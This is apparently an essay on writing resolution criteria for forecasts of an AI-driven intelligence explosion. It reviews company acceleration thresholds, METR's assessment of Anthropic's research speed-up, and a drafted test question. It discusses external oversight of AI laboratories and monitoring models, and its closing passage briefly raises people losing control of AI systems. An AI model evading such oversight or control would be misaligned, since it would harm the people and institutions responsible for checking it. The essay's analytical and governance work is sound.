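| Yearly fall in the compute needed for a fixed level of performance | How fast algorithms are improving | Mixes algorithms with better data and effects of scale |
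| Number of AI researchers | Whether hiring sped up | Can rise during automation, because the work left to people becomes more valuable |
| How research compute is divided among activities | Whether experiments got more compute | Companies need a system for classifying use |
| Compute as a share of research spending | Whether machines are replacing labour | Also rises if chips get more expensive |
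| How researchers spend their time | Whether they have moved from doing research to directing AI | Shifts in company priorities can look the same |
| Randomised comparisons of people, AI and mixed teams on research tasks | How large the uplift is | Skilled participants are expensive |

Chan and colleagues think a company could relatively easily report its headcount, how it divides its compute, and what share of its spending goes to compute. None of the fourteen metrics tracks spending on data, so a forecaster who wants to rule that out as a cause would have to ask for the figure separately.

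Anthropic has begun to publish figures of this kind. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports the share of the company's research that AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company allocates compute. The figures on AI's share of research and on compute are relevant to attribution. A resolver would also need those figures for the base period, because they cannot tell from a single snapshot whether experimental compute grew faster than usual.

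With such records, a resolver could account for the causes of a speedup. Suppose algorithmic progress at a laboratory is three times as fast as in the base period. Experimental compute is twice what the old trend predicted, and the number of researchers is 1.5 times what its old trend predicted. If labour and compute matter equally, these increases explain a factor of √2 × √1.5, or 1.73. Dividing 3 by 1.73 leaves a factor of 1.73 unexplained.

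The remainder combines any effect of AI with better data, methods that people invented and measurement errors. A separate estimate of uplift can test how much of it AI explains. If a trial found that AI made researchers three times as productive, AI would explain a factor of √3, or 1.73, which is the whole remainder. If the trial found an uplift of 1.5, AI would explain a factor of 1.22 and leave a factor of 1.41 unexplained.

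The criterion has to specify whether to attribute that unexplained part to AI. If AI gets credit for it by default, a company's poor records of its data and hiring make a Yes more likely. If AI gets credit only for what the trial supports, poor measurement makes a No more likely, and a real explosion might go unrecognised. The second rule is safer for a claim this large.

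## Company thresholds and evidence from inside the laboratories

The companies that hold these records have also written their own tests for an acceleration. Each leading developer has a safety policy listing AI abilities that would call for extra precautions, including the ability to speed up AI research. On 9 November 2026 Anthropic published its judgement that its newest model had not met the company's threshold, and the next day it told investors that the company itself had met it. Both statements can be true because of how Anthropic worded the threshold, so the case is useful to anyone drafting a forecast.

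### Three thresholds

According to Cotra, the version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect in July 2026 has two conditions. The first is that Anthropic observes or expects overall capabilities to be improving twice as fast as their fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to AI research. The second is that the speed-up plausibly comes from AI automating that research, rather than from faster growth in compute or other inputs.

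The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets a much higher bar for its "critical" level of AI self-improvement. A model reaches this level if it causes improvements as large as the one from OpenAI's o1 to its o3 in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024 (for example, in four weeks), and keeps up that pace for several months. A model also reaches it by being a superhuman research scientist, however fast progress is at the time.

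The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework applies when the use of AI has led to progress "substantially accelerating" from historical rates. An earlier 2025 version gave a doubling as an example and 2020 to 2024 as the base period. The September version omits both details, so two readers can no longer check each other's judgments about whether progress has accelerated enough.

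| | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceleration factor | 2 | 5 | No number |
| Base period | Fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much | 2024 | "Historical rates" |
| Minimum duration | None in Cotra's summary | Several months | None |
| Cause | Plausibly AI | The model itself | Use of AI |

Suppose that, for six months, AI made one company's progress three times as fast as it had ever been. That would meet Anthropic's threshold but not OpenAI's, and Google DeepMind would have to decide whether the speedup was "substantial". Each company decides for itself whether its threshold has been met, although outsiders may advise it or review its reasoning.

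Anthropic's base period has no dates, so people can disagree about which years it covers. The company's October 2024 policy was more exact. It set the threshold at a year in which the effective compute of the world's most capable model grew as much as it had in two average years between early 2018 and early 2024. Anthropic estimated that this would be a thousandfold increase.

Under the newer wording, someone has to decide how long a rate must last to count as "sustained". A company's score on a capability index might rise at 12 points a year for ten months, then at 18 for ten months, and then at 29. The latest rate would be 1.9 times the average of the two earlier rates but only 1.6 times the faster one. If ten months is long enough to count as sustained, the comparison is with the faster rate, and the company is well short of a doubling.

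### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Outsiders have tested a claim of this kind in depth at one company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether Anthropic's capabilities were growing faster than before and how much of any acceleration came from AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, holding about fifteen interviews and studying internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI.

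METR also saw measurements from both main stages of training, Anthropic's own analyses of its speed-up, and forecasts for a future model. It did not ask to try the unreleased models, so it relied on Anthropic's scores for them. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic could turn down individual requests but METR alone controlled the methods and conclusions.

One of the most useful records was the date each model became available to most Anthropic employees. METR could use these dates to put released and unreleased models on the same timeline, which nobody can do with public launch dates.

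METR took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free use of its models, mostly for data analysis. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety and improving capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion on the matter. The check could have helped identify the cause of any speedup, because a company that moves compute from safety to capabilities research may speed up without any help from AI.

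Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate covers well-specified tasks, which a computer or a language model can grade. METR would not have been surprised if the speedup were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

### What the index showed

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's internal capability index. METR estimated that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, so the company had made about two years of its earlier progress in one. Other choices gave other answers:

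| Analysis | Acceleration factor |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR's analysis with models from all developers | 1.4 |

The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 reflects only the uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa explains that the wider range comes from changing an assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, and that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. A drafter who names AECI as the measure would therefore also have to name the statistical model.

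Even the main analysis does not show that the pace had doubled. If we treat the interval as a rough bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the chance that the true factor was at least 2 is about 40%. The chance that it was at least 1.5 is about 97% if the main analysis is the right one.

METR offered two explanations for why the figure is lower, at 1.4, when all developers are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' ability, which would make their later growth look too steep. Alternatively, other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks. As with Mythos Preview, the verdict depends on whether the forecast is about one company or the industry.

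Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone could suggest a single jump when the Mythos models appeared, with progress at the same rate before and after. Newer internal models made that interpretation much harder to defend and raised the estimate from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic document, to 1.9.

A jump may still explain part of the rise. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) had an AI model redraw METR's graph in several ways. A jump at Mythos followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before matched the points quite well. dprkay noticed that two of the unreleased models shared dates with public ones and scored within 1.7 points of them. A gap of 1.7 points is only three weeks of progress at the new pace of 29 points a year. If the models in each pair are versions of the same underlying model, as dprkay suspects,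 the graph contains fewer independent observations than it appears to.

### How much of it came from AI

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for most of it by October 2026, perhaps 80%. It thought other factors had probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025.

The blogger nostalgebraist proposes one such factor in a comment added to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024) after METR published. The 2024 speed-up on Epoch's public index came mostly from OpenAI, which introduced reasoning models that year. The slope for Anthropic's models did not change in 2024 but roughly doubled in late 2025. Each company therefore sped up once, by about the same proportion. Nobody attributes OpenAI's speed-up to AI agents, because agents were not yet good enough. Anthropic's might then have come from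 the same improvement in training, made a year later.

This explanation fits METR's view of late 2025 and would also explain why Anthropic's earlier progress looked slow. It is harder to reconcile with METR's judgement that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration by the following October, but Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for that judgement. A late change in training methods should produce a steeper line that stays straight, whereas AI that increasingly speeds up its own development should make the line bend upwards. A year of data after the break is too little to tell the two explanations apart.

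Anthropic's researchers also disagreed about the cause. One told METR that people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they were now trying far more with AI. Another thought hiring was probably the largest factor.

In informal polls on the company's Slack, staff used emoji reactions to vote on how much faster the best internal model made them. The average in October was about twelve times, which METR treated as very loose evidence. In a March 2026 poll that Anthropic describes in *When AI builds itself*, the median answer among 130 research staff was four times, and the company thought the true figure was somewhat lower. The results suggest that uplift rose over the summer, but the size of the increase is unclear because the polls differed in format, respondents and models.

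AI was still mainly helping people do research. METR understood that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, but researchers described "signs of life". METR found no bottleneck that would clearly stop the acceleration, though it could not publish that analysis.

### The redactions

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment, and it redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, the redacted evidence included estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measurements, and details of forecasts. A resolver would need the estimates of algorithmic progress to separate better methods from larger training runs.

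METR negotiated the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. It published a table of what it had seen but could not describe. Readers therefore know roughly where the gaps are, but METR acknowledged that they must rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for applying the scaling policy, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, though "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the company's research. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. That concern is reasonable, because publishing a method for speeding up AI research might spread the acceleration that the policy exists to control. But it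 also gives companies the most reason to withhold the records that are most useful for attribution.

Full publication might not have ended the argument. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were significantly uncertain about it. METR also noted that criticising a company's redactions could affect METR's future access. A resolver who depends on a company for repeated access has a reason to soften criticism of it, even if nobody applies pressure.

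### Did Anthropic meet its threshold?

Earlier in 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's February case that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the published evidence inadequate. The case relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse answer options, and Anthropic had counted one missing response as negative. METR agreed mainly because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the February report relied substantially on internal tests and monitoring that the public could not see.

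Anthropic then revised its threshold and discussed the change in a section of its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. In the public version, the company stated that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". The private version was less definite. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two, and the company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the overall factor exceeded two.

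METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". I think METR was right. 1.97 is only 0.03 below two, while the interval around METR's own estimate from the capability index is 1.3 wide. Measurements this rough can't show whether the factor was above or below two.

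METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. It also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Chan and Huamani's Associated Press article, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), reported METR's overall view that the public report "understates the level of acceleration".

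The rest of the dispute took about a week. In early November, Anthropic warned in the prospectus for its planned public share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR published its assessment on 5 November. The next day Cotra, who works at METR but had not seen the unredacted version, wrote that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already.

On 9 November, in the document accompanying Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic judged that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day it amended the prospectus again. In the new passage, which Zinner (2026) quotes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, the company said it had determined that it met the threshold because of "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than what it had observed from current models. Zinner points out that the first document is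 about a single model, while the prospectus is about where the company expects its research to go.

The prospectus is good evidence of what Anthropic decided, because a company can face legal action for misleading investors. It is weaker evidence about the acceleration itself. Anthropic also had incentives both to overstate and to understate the acceleration, since faster progress may attract investors but meeting a safety threshold may alarm them.

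### Observe, expect, plausibly

The answer changes with small changes to the wording, even if the evidence stays the same.

| Wording of the threshold | Verdict in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic observes or expects a doubling, plausibly due to AI | Met, by Anthropic's own determination |
| Anthropic observes a doubling, plausibly due to AI | Disputed |
| AI alone doubles the pace | Not met at METR's central estimates |
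| A panel is at least 80% sure that the pace has doubled | Probably not met |

If the policy required Anthropic to observe a doubling, Anthropic's filing would imply that the company had not met the threshold. Cotra could still answer that METR had observed one. The policy's wording also leaves open whether unreleased models count.

The word "expect" makes the threshold depend on a forecast, so a forecasting question that used this wording would be circular. If Anthropic's progress slowed in 2027, the company would still have met its threshold in November 2026, because it really did hold that expectation when it made the determination. Cotra's summary gives no limit on how far ahead the company may look, so a company that expected a doubling in three years could arguably meet the condition today.

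"Plausibly" is a low standard for attributing the acceleration to AI. METR's guess of 80% meets it, but a guess of 30% would too. Two incompatible explanations can both be plausible, so someone could accept that the acceleration was plausibly due to AI and also plausibly due to a late change in training methods. If the standard were "more likely than not", at most one of them could meet it.

The threshold also applies to the acceleration as a whole, so AI does not have to double the pace by itself. If AI supplied 80% of a 1.9-fold acceleration, it sped up the work by a factor of about 1.7, whether the 80% is a share of the added speed or of the logarithm of the acceleration. That estimate would not meet a threshold that required AI alone to double the pace.

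The words "expect" and "plausibly" make more sense in a safety policy than in a bet. METR calls Anthropic's threshold an early warning, and a warning should come before the danger is certain. Anthropic loses some time and money if it takes precautions too early, but the harm from taking them too late could be much greater. Wrongly marking down a forecaster doesn't prevent any such harm. Someone who copies a company's threshold into a question should therefore remove "expect" and replace "plausibly" with a stated probability.

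The simplest alternative is a question about the company's announcement, such as "Will Anthropic state in a securities filing by 31 December 2026 that it has met its AI research threshold?" That question would have resolved Yes on 10 November, even if Anthropic had been mistaken about its future models.

### Google DeepMind's contrary report

In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported that its progress had not sped up significantly. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026), AI wrote most of the company's production code, but its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

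In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026).

These two accounts can be consistent. If ideas are getting harder to find, AI could be a major factor in the gains while only keeping progress at its old pace, which is an acceleration factor of 1. The laboratory might also have sped up between the period covered by the report and the interview. A resolver should give more weight to the report, because it refers to a measured trend, and treat the interview as a reason to ask for newer data. No outside team has examined Google DeepMind's records as METR examined Anthropic's, so the steady trend is still the company's own account.

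Figures from different companies are also hard to compare. Google DeepMind's 88% leaves 12% of code changes with no human contribution, while Anthropic's figure for research and development work that AI did with no more than broad direction was 26% in August. Google DeepMind's figure counts code changes and Anthropic's covers a wider range of work, so they don't show that Anthropic was twice as automated. A person who gives broad direction might also count as "steering" under Google DeepMind's definition. OpenAI's figure is a hundredfold rise in the share of research compute used for AI coding, which could describe a rise from 0.1% to 10% or from 0.5% to 50%.

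### What companies choose to measure

Anthropic has published more internal figures than most companies. *When AI builds itself* reports a test in which Claude has to make the training code for a small model run faster. Claude Opus 4 achieved a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview achieved a 52-fold speed-up in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach fourfold. The test shows that AI had become very good at a well-defined part of research, but this does not make a company's model training 52 times faster.

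Anthropic also tested research judgement. It selected 129 moments from real work sessions in which a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour, and asked Claude to propose the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared Claude's choice with the researcher's. It preferred the AI's choice 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% for Mythos Preview. Because Anthropic picked moments when people had chosen badly, the result is weak evidence about whether Claude has better judgement overall. The improvement between models is more informative, unless the grader simply came to favour choices resembling its own.

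A simple count can have an uncertain base period. Anthropic reports an eightfold increase in code per engineer, measured against 2021 to 2025 in one place and against 2024 in another. Output per engineer was flat until the end of 2024 and then rose. If it averaged twice the old level in 2025, the average for 2021 to 2025 would be 1.2 times the old level, and eight times that average would be 9.6 times the 2024 level.

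Records of pretraining loss go back further. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the losses for the company's models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra and for an unreleased model. Kaplan responded with Anthropic's record on 4 December. A Chinese technology outlet's report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), notes that Anthropic's record begins with the first Claude in 2023 and includes three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. The November model had a much lower loss than its predecessors and scored well above Fable 5.2 on Anthropic's capability measure.

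These curves give a resolver a continuous record, rather than a single snapshot, of both the base period and models the public has never used. But loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, and outsiders cannot recalculate the figures.

Pachocki published the loss curve to support a proposal that laboratories adopt common limits, based partly on loss, and pause at each one until they can monitor their models well enough. If companies adopted such limits, the curve would become a poor measure for a forecast, because a company might stop at a limit for months although it could go further, or improve its models through reinforcement learning instead. Anthropic similarly expects that its own published measures of automation, oversight and compute would shift if companies coordinated to slow down.

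### What private evidence can prove

The terms of access have improved. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published in October, covered another part of the August report. For that review, METR's staff worked only from the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it did not remove anything. For the later assessment, METR had data, interviews and the right to reveal where its conclusions depended on redacted material. Anthropic now plans to embed evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams.

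One weakness of the METR assessment is that readers have to trust a single team's judgement. Using several evaluators would help. If two teams separately estimated the acceleration factor and AI's share before seeing each other's results, a resolver could see how much the estimates depended on the team. Both estimates would still be affected by any error in the company's data.

A judging panel could also read the unredacted assessment under a confidentiality agreement and publish only its verdict, which would address McCandlish's objection about helping competitors. The company would have to agree before the question opened, because it might refuse once it knew which verdict it would prefer. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's more forceful suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, but a forecaster cannot count on that happening before a deadline.

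I would accept evidence like METR's for judging whether a named company has more likely than not sped up. The evidence is too weak to show with 80% confidence that the pace has doubled. It is even weaker on what caused any speedup, because readers cannot examine the reasons behind METR's figure for AI's share. It also cannot show that no company has accelerated, since a company can decline to let outsiders in.

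The standard of proof also determines how large the estimated acceleration must be for a question to resolve Yes. Suppose a panel treats METR's range of 1.3 to 3 as an 80% interval, again on a logarithmic scale. With that much uncertainty, the panel would need a central estimate of about 2.6 to be 80% sure that Anthropic had at least doubled its pace. METR's estimate of 2 is too low for that, but it leaves only about a 2% chance that the true factor is 4 or more, so the same evidence would support a confident No on whether Anthropic had quadrupled its pace.

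## A complete question, drafted and tested

The question below is an illustration, and other drafters could reasonably choose other numbers. It uses public scores to determine whether AI progress has accelerated enough. A panel with access to company records decides the cause, because scores cannot show why progress accelerated.

> By 31 December 2030, will AI's contribution to AI research have made the best public AI models improve at least five times as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025?

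| Clause | Wording |
|---|---|
| Scale | Points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each reading, the resolver takes all scores, old and new, from the same data file. |
| Models | Any company's model counts from the first day the general public could use it, free or for a fee. Trials for selected customers do not count. Cheating on a test counts as failure. |
| Base rate | The rise in the record score from 1 March 2024 to 31 October 2025, in points a year. |
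| Main window | Any twelve months that begin on or after 1 January 2027 and end on the last day of a quarter, up to 31 December 2030. The record must rise at least five times as fast as the base rate. |
| Burst window | Alternatively, any three months between the same dates that end on the last day of a month. The record must rise at least ten times as fast as the base rate. |
| Margin of error | The resolver recalculates the acceleration factor 10,000 times with randomly redrawn benchmarks. The lower end of the 95% interval must be above the threshold. |
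| Cause | The panel must be at least 80% sure that the record would have risen less than half as far if companies had had the same staff and research compute but only the AI tools of October 2025. |
| Panel | Seven named people with no financial stake, plus three named substitutes. At least five must vote, after inspecting records at the company whose models contributed most to the rise. The median of their private probabilities decides. |
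| Replacement | If Epoch stops publishing the index, or the best score is between 10% and 90% on fewer than three of its benchmarks, the resolver uses the last reading before that. If that reading does not pass, the panel uses a successor that Epoch names, or builds one by the same method with at least ten models in common. |
| Default | No, unless a window passes every test. |
| Annulment | The question closes without an answer if no usable index remains and no earlier window has passed, or if a window passes on the index but the panel cannot inspect the records or gather five votes. |
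| Judgement | The panel accepts evidence for six months after a window ends and votes within nine. The last possible verdict is due on 30 September 2031. |

### Reasons for the clauses

The deadline is in the question itself because people copy questions without their rules. *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up*, a guide from the forecasting software company FutureSearch, recommends putting it there and warns that a tidied-up summary of the rules can drop the details that decide close cases. The panel should work from original documents because news reports can drop such details too. METR compared Anthropic's recent pace with the company's average from March 2024 to October 2025, but Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) described the company as working about twice as quickly as "a year ago", which is a different base period.

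Five years of progress in one is a fair reading of "years into months", and OpenAI's threshold for its highest level of AI self-improvement uses the same factor. Most ordinary causes would not produce a speedup that large. For example, if companies had been holding models back for six months before release and then stopped, the public record would show eighteen months of progress in twelve, a factor of 1.5.

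The base period ends in October 2025 because one that ran until the question opened would include most of 2026, when AI may already have been speeding up research. The earlier end date avoids most of this problem, and using METR's dates lets the panel compare company records with the public index. But the period includes the one-off jump of about 4.7 points when reasoning models arrived in September 2024. Spread over twenty months, the jump adds about 2.8 points a year to the base rate, and so about 14 points to the rise required for a Yes.

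With a threshold this high, the resolver can subtract the record at the start of the window from the record at the end. Chance might move each record by a point or two, but that hardly matters when the required rise is nearly 80 points, though it would if the required rise were 15. A fitted line could introduce a larger error, because it can overstate a sudden jump in the middle of the window by 50%.

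The burst window is for an acceleration too short to meet the twelve-month threshold. Its threshold is higher because short windows are noisier.

The margin of error makes the main threshold stricter than it looks. In METR's analysis of Anthropic, the lower end of the interval was about a fifth below the estimate. With similar uncertainty here, the record would have to rise about 6.3 times as fast as before for the lower end to reach five.

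The cause clause requires AI to have more than doubled the pace of progress after all other causes are counted. If extra compute doubled the pace and better AI tools tripled it, progress would be six times as fast. Without the tools, progress would have been only twice as fast, a third of the actual pace, so the panel should vote Yes. The panel should give little weight to staff surveys like the one in Anthropic's February risk report, which METR (2026) found to be weak evidence.

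The panel also needs access to company records. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access, but other companies may refuse. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could require companies to accept embedded auditors or supervisors, and compare this to the regulation of nuclear power and banking. Until a law requires this, the drafter should get written access agreements from the leading companies before the question opens. A refusal can annul the question only after the index has passed, so any question annulled this way might otherwise have resolved Yes.

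Some annulments are avoidable. In the sample from Bosse and colleagues, an expert found that three questions needed annulment, two of them because the permitted sources did not publish the required figures. A drafter can prevent this by calculating the base rate from Epoch's file before the question opens. The same study is a reason to be careful with AI resolvers. Its three agents built on Gemini 3 Pro would have annulled none of the 1,499 questions, although the expert's sample suggests that about 4% needed annulment.

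### The index may run out of tests

If the base rate is 15.5 points a year, Epoch's estimate for record models after April 2024, a Yes requires a rise of about 78 points in twelve months. That is more than twice the total rise from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Under the formula that links the index to METR's time horizon, a 78-point rise would multiply the horizon by about 200,000. If models could do 16-hour tasks at the start of the window, by the end they could do tasks that take one person about 1,600 working years.

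Nobody has tests that hard, and the formula may not hold that far beyond the data. So the index is most likely to fail when the answer should be Yes. The replacement clause may then decide the outcome.

Epoch's method makes a successor easier to build, because nobody has to time people on tasks that would take them decades. The panel would still need problems that some models solve and others do not, and a reliable way to grade the answers. Somebody should set aside money for this before the question opens, because a panel that has to raise funds during an explosion will probably be too late.

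### Results on seven cases

The table applies the rules to two past events, with the dates shifted, and to five imagined ones.

| Case | What the index shows | Result | Is the result right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 2024 speed-up | 1.9 times the earlier pace | No | Yes. New training methods are the likely cause. |
| Anthropic in 2026 | 1.9 times on its own index, 1.4 with all developers | No | Yes. |
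| A surge from compute alone in 2029 | 6 times, and the panel finds it would have been 5.5 without better AI tools | No | Yes, though the acceleration was real. |
| One company runs at ten times its old pace for six months and releases nothing | No change | No | No. An explosion happened in secret. |
| Leading companies agree to pause for all of 2028, and progress is steady afterwards | A slower year, then the old pace | No | Yes, but it does not show what would have happened without the pause. |
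| The best score rises 40 points in six months, then the tests run out | About half the required rise | A successor index decides; without one, annulled | Yes. Nobody can know from the old index. |
| AI takes over all research in July 2029 | About 3.5 times over 2030 | No | Only because the deadline comes too soon. |

The secret burst could still count if the company released its models in time. Six months at ten times the base rate is five years of progress, so if the company had been at the frontier when the burst began, a release in early 2030 would raise the public record by about 78 points at once. The factor would be close to the threshold and might not meet it once the margin of error was included. If the company kept its models until 2031, the event would not count at all. This gap is serious because Chan and colleagues warn that substantial automation could take place without anyone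 outside noticing.

Mowshowitz noted that adding unreleased models to Anthropic's public ones raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9. But if the panel counted unreleased models, companies that share them would have later and better scores than those that do not, and the base period includes no such models for most companies. It would be cleaner to ask a separate question about each company that grants access and compare the same kind of internal models in both periods.

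The last case in the table uses the growth example in which progress becomes ten times as fast 17 months after full automation. If progress then stayed at that pace, and the index rose in step with software, the twelve-month average would reach five about 20 months after full automation. This question would therefore resolve Yes only if AI took over all research by about the end of April 2029. A forecaster who expects full automation in 2030 should answer No, even if an explosion seems certain to follow, or ask for a later deadline.

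Another test is to read the reasoning behind the first few forecasts, as FutureSearch advises. If the forecasters argue about what the question means instead of what will happen, the criteria need more work.

### A threshold of two

In Anthropic's case, METR's main estimate was 1.9, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The standard of proof decides the outcome if the threshold is two, which falls inside that interval, but makes no difference if the threshold is five, which is above it.

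| Rule | Result | Smallest estimate that would pass |
|---|---|---|
| The lower end of the interval must reach 2 | No | About 2.5 |
| The best estimate must reach 2 | No, by 0.1 | 2.0 |
| A doubling must be plausible, meaning that the interval includes 2 or more | Yes | About 1.4 |

The last column assumes that the interval's width stays proportional to the estimate. Under that assumption, the estimate needed to count as "twice as fast" ranges from 1.4 to 2.5, depending on the rule. The lower-bound rule would usually give a No even if the company had exactly doubled its pace. The "plausibly" rule is too lenient, since it would also give a Yes to "Has Anthropic's pace failed to double?"

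The "plausibly" standard suits an early warning, and METR used it that way for Anthropic's July models. In a bet on a doubling, the best-estimate rule is fairer to both sides, although a difference of 0.1 would then decide the payment. Bettors who dislike this could make the payment rise steadily with the estimate, from nothing at 1.5 to the full amount at 2.5. With Anthropic's estimate of 1.9, the payment would be 40% of the full amount.

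### Linked questions

Because the question combines several events, two forecasters can give it the same probability and still disagree about those events. Suppose one forecaster gives a 50% chance that progress becomes five times as fast and, if it does, a 30% chance that the panel credits AI. Another puts these probabilities at 20% and 75%. Both should give the full question 15%, even though the first forecaster thinks the speedup is more than twice as likely as the second does.

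Four linked questions would separate their views:

- Automation: By 31 December 2029, will outside evaluators confirm that AI does at least 90% of the research and development work at a leading company with no more than broad direction from people?
- Acceleration: Will the index pass the main or burst window, whatever the cause?
- Cause: If it passes, will the panel credit AI under the cause clause?
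- Economic effect: Will the International Monetary Fund's first *World Economic Outlook* of 2036 show world output in any year from 2028 to 2035 at least 30% above its earlier peak?

The automation question would need a list of leading companies and a fixed method for counting work. Anthropic's own figure was 26% in August 2026, so 90% is far above the current level but easy to imagine by 2029.

The combination of answers would tell a reader more than any one of them:

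| Automation | Acceleration | Cause is AI | Economic effect | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Not asked | No | AI does the research, but a shortage of compute or harder problems hold progress back. |
| No | Yes | No | No | More chips, better data or a new training method sped up progress. |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | No | An explosion happened in AI, but the economy has not yet changed much. |
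| Yes | No | Not asked | Yes | AI improved steadily until it could replace workers across the economy. |

In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan and colleagues recommend combining their metrics for a similar reason. No single metric tracks automation or its effects perfectly, but one can make up for another's weaknesses. In the compute surge test case, for example, the full question resolves No, just as it would after a decade in which nothing unusual happened, while the linked questions would record the acceleration and rule out AI as the cause.

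Separate questions also help when evidence is missing. If a company refused to let the panel in, the cause question would be annulled, but the acceleration question would still resolve.

### A conditional question for a slowdown

A slowdown is realistically possible. OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed common limits on AI development, and Kaplan responded that he was eager to work on shared measures to pace it. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider limiting how much AI capabilities can increase in a given period. If such a limit were below five times the base rate, and companies obeyed it, the full question could only resolve No.

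A conditional question asks what will happen if no slowdown takes place:

> If no agreed slowdown takes effect first, will the full question resolve Yes?

If a slowdown takes effect first, the resolver annuls the conditional question. A workable definition of a slowdown is a law or public commitment that, for at least 90 consecutive days, stops at least two of the three companies with the highest-scoring models from developing more capable ones, or limits their progress to less than five times the base rate. A commitment to stop at a future limit would not count until the companies had reached that limit and stopped. The definition should not depend on one technical measure. Kaplan lists three drawbacks of basing a limit on pretraining loss, so companies may choose something else.

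Suppose forecasters give a 40% chance to a slowdown. They think the chance of an explosion is 30% if there is no slowdown and 5% if there is one. Their unconditional forecast should then be 0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 5%, or 20%. Much of their doubt is about whether companies will keep going, but a reader who saw only the 20% might conclude that they doubt the technology.

The 30% is too low as an estimate of the chance of an explosion if nobody could slow down. Companies are more likely to stop when progress looks alarming, so the cases without a slowdown include too few of the alarming ones. In a simple example, AI research is equally likely to be on a fast or a slow path. Without a slowdown, an explosion would happen on 60% of fast paths and 15% of slow ones. Companies slow down on 60% of fast paths and 20% of slow ones. The overall chance of a slowdown is then 40%, and the chance of an explosion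 in the remaining cases is (0.2 × 60% + 0.4 × 15%) / 0.6, or 30%, as before. If nobody ever slowed down, the chance would be the average of 60% and 15%, or about 38%. A government should therefore not use the difference between two conditional forecasts to estimate what a slowdown would achieve.

### When the event prevents a verdict or a payment

An intelligence explosion might destroy the institutions that would judge whether it had happened. People could lose control of AI systems, a war could start over them, or a government could classify the leading models and deny the panel access. A bettor who was right about the explosion might then never collect.

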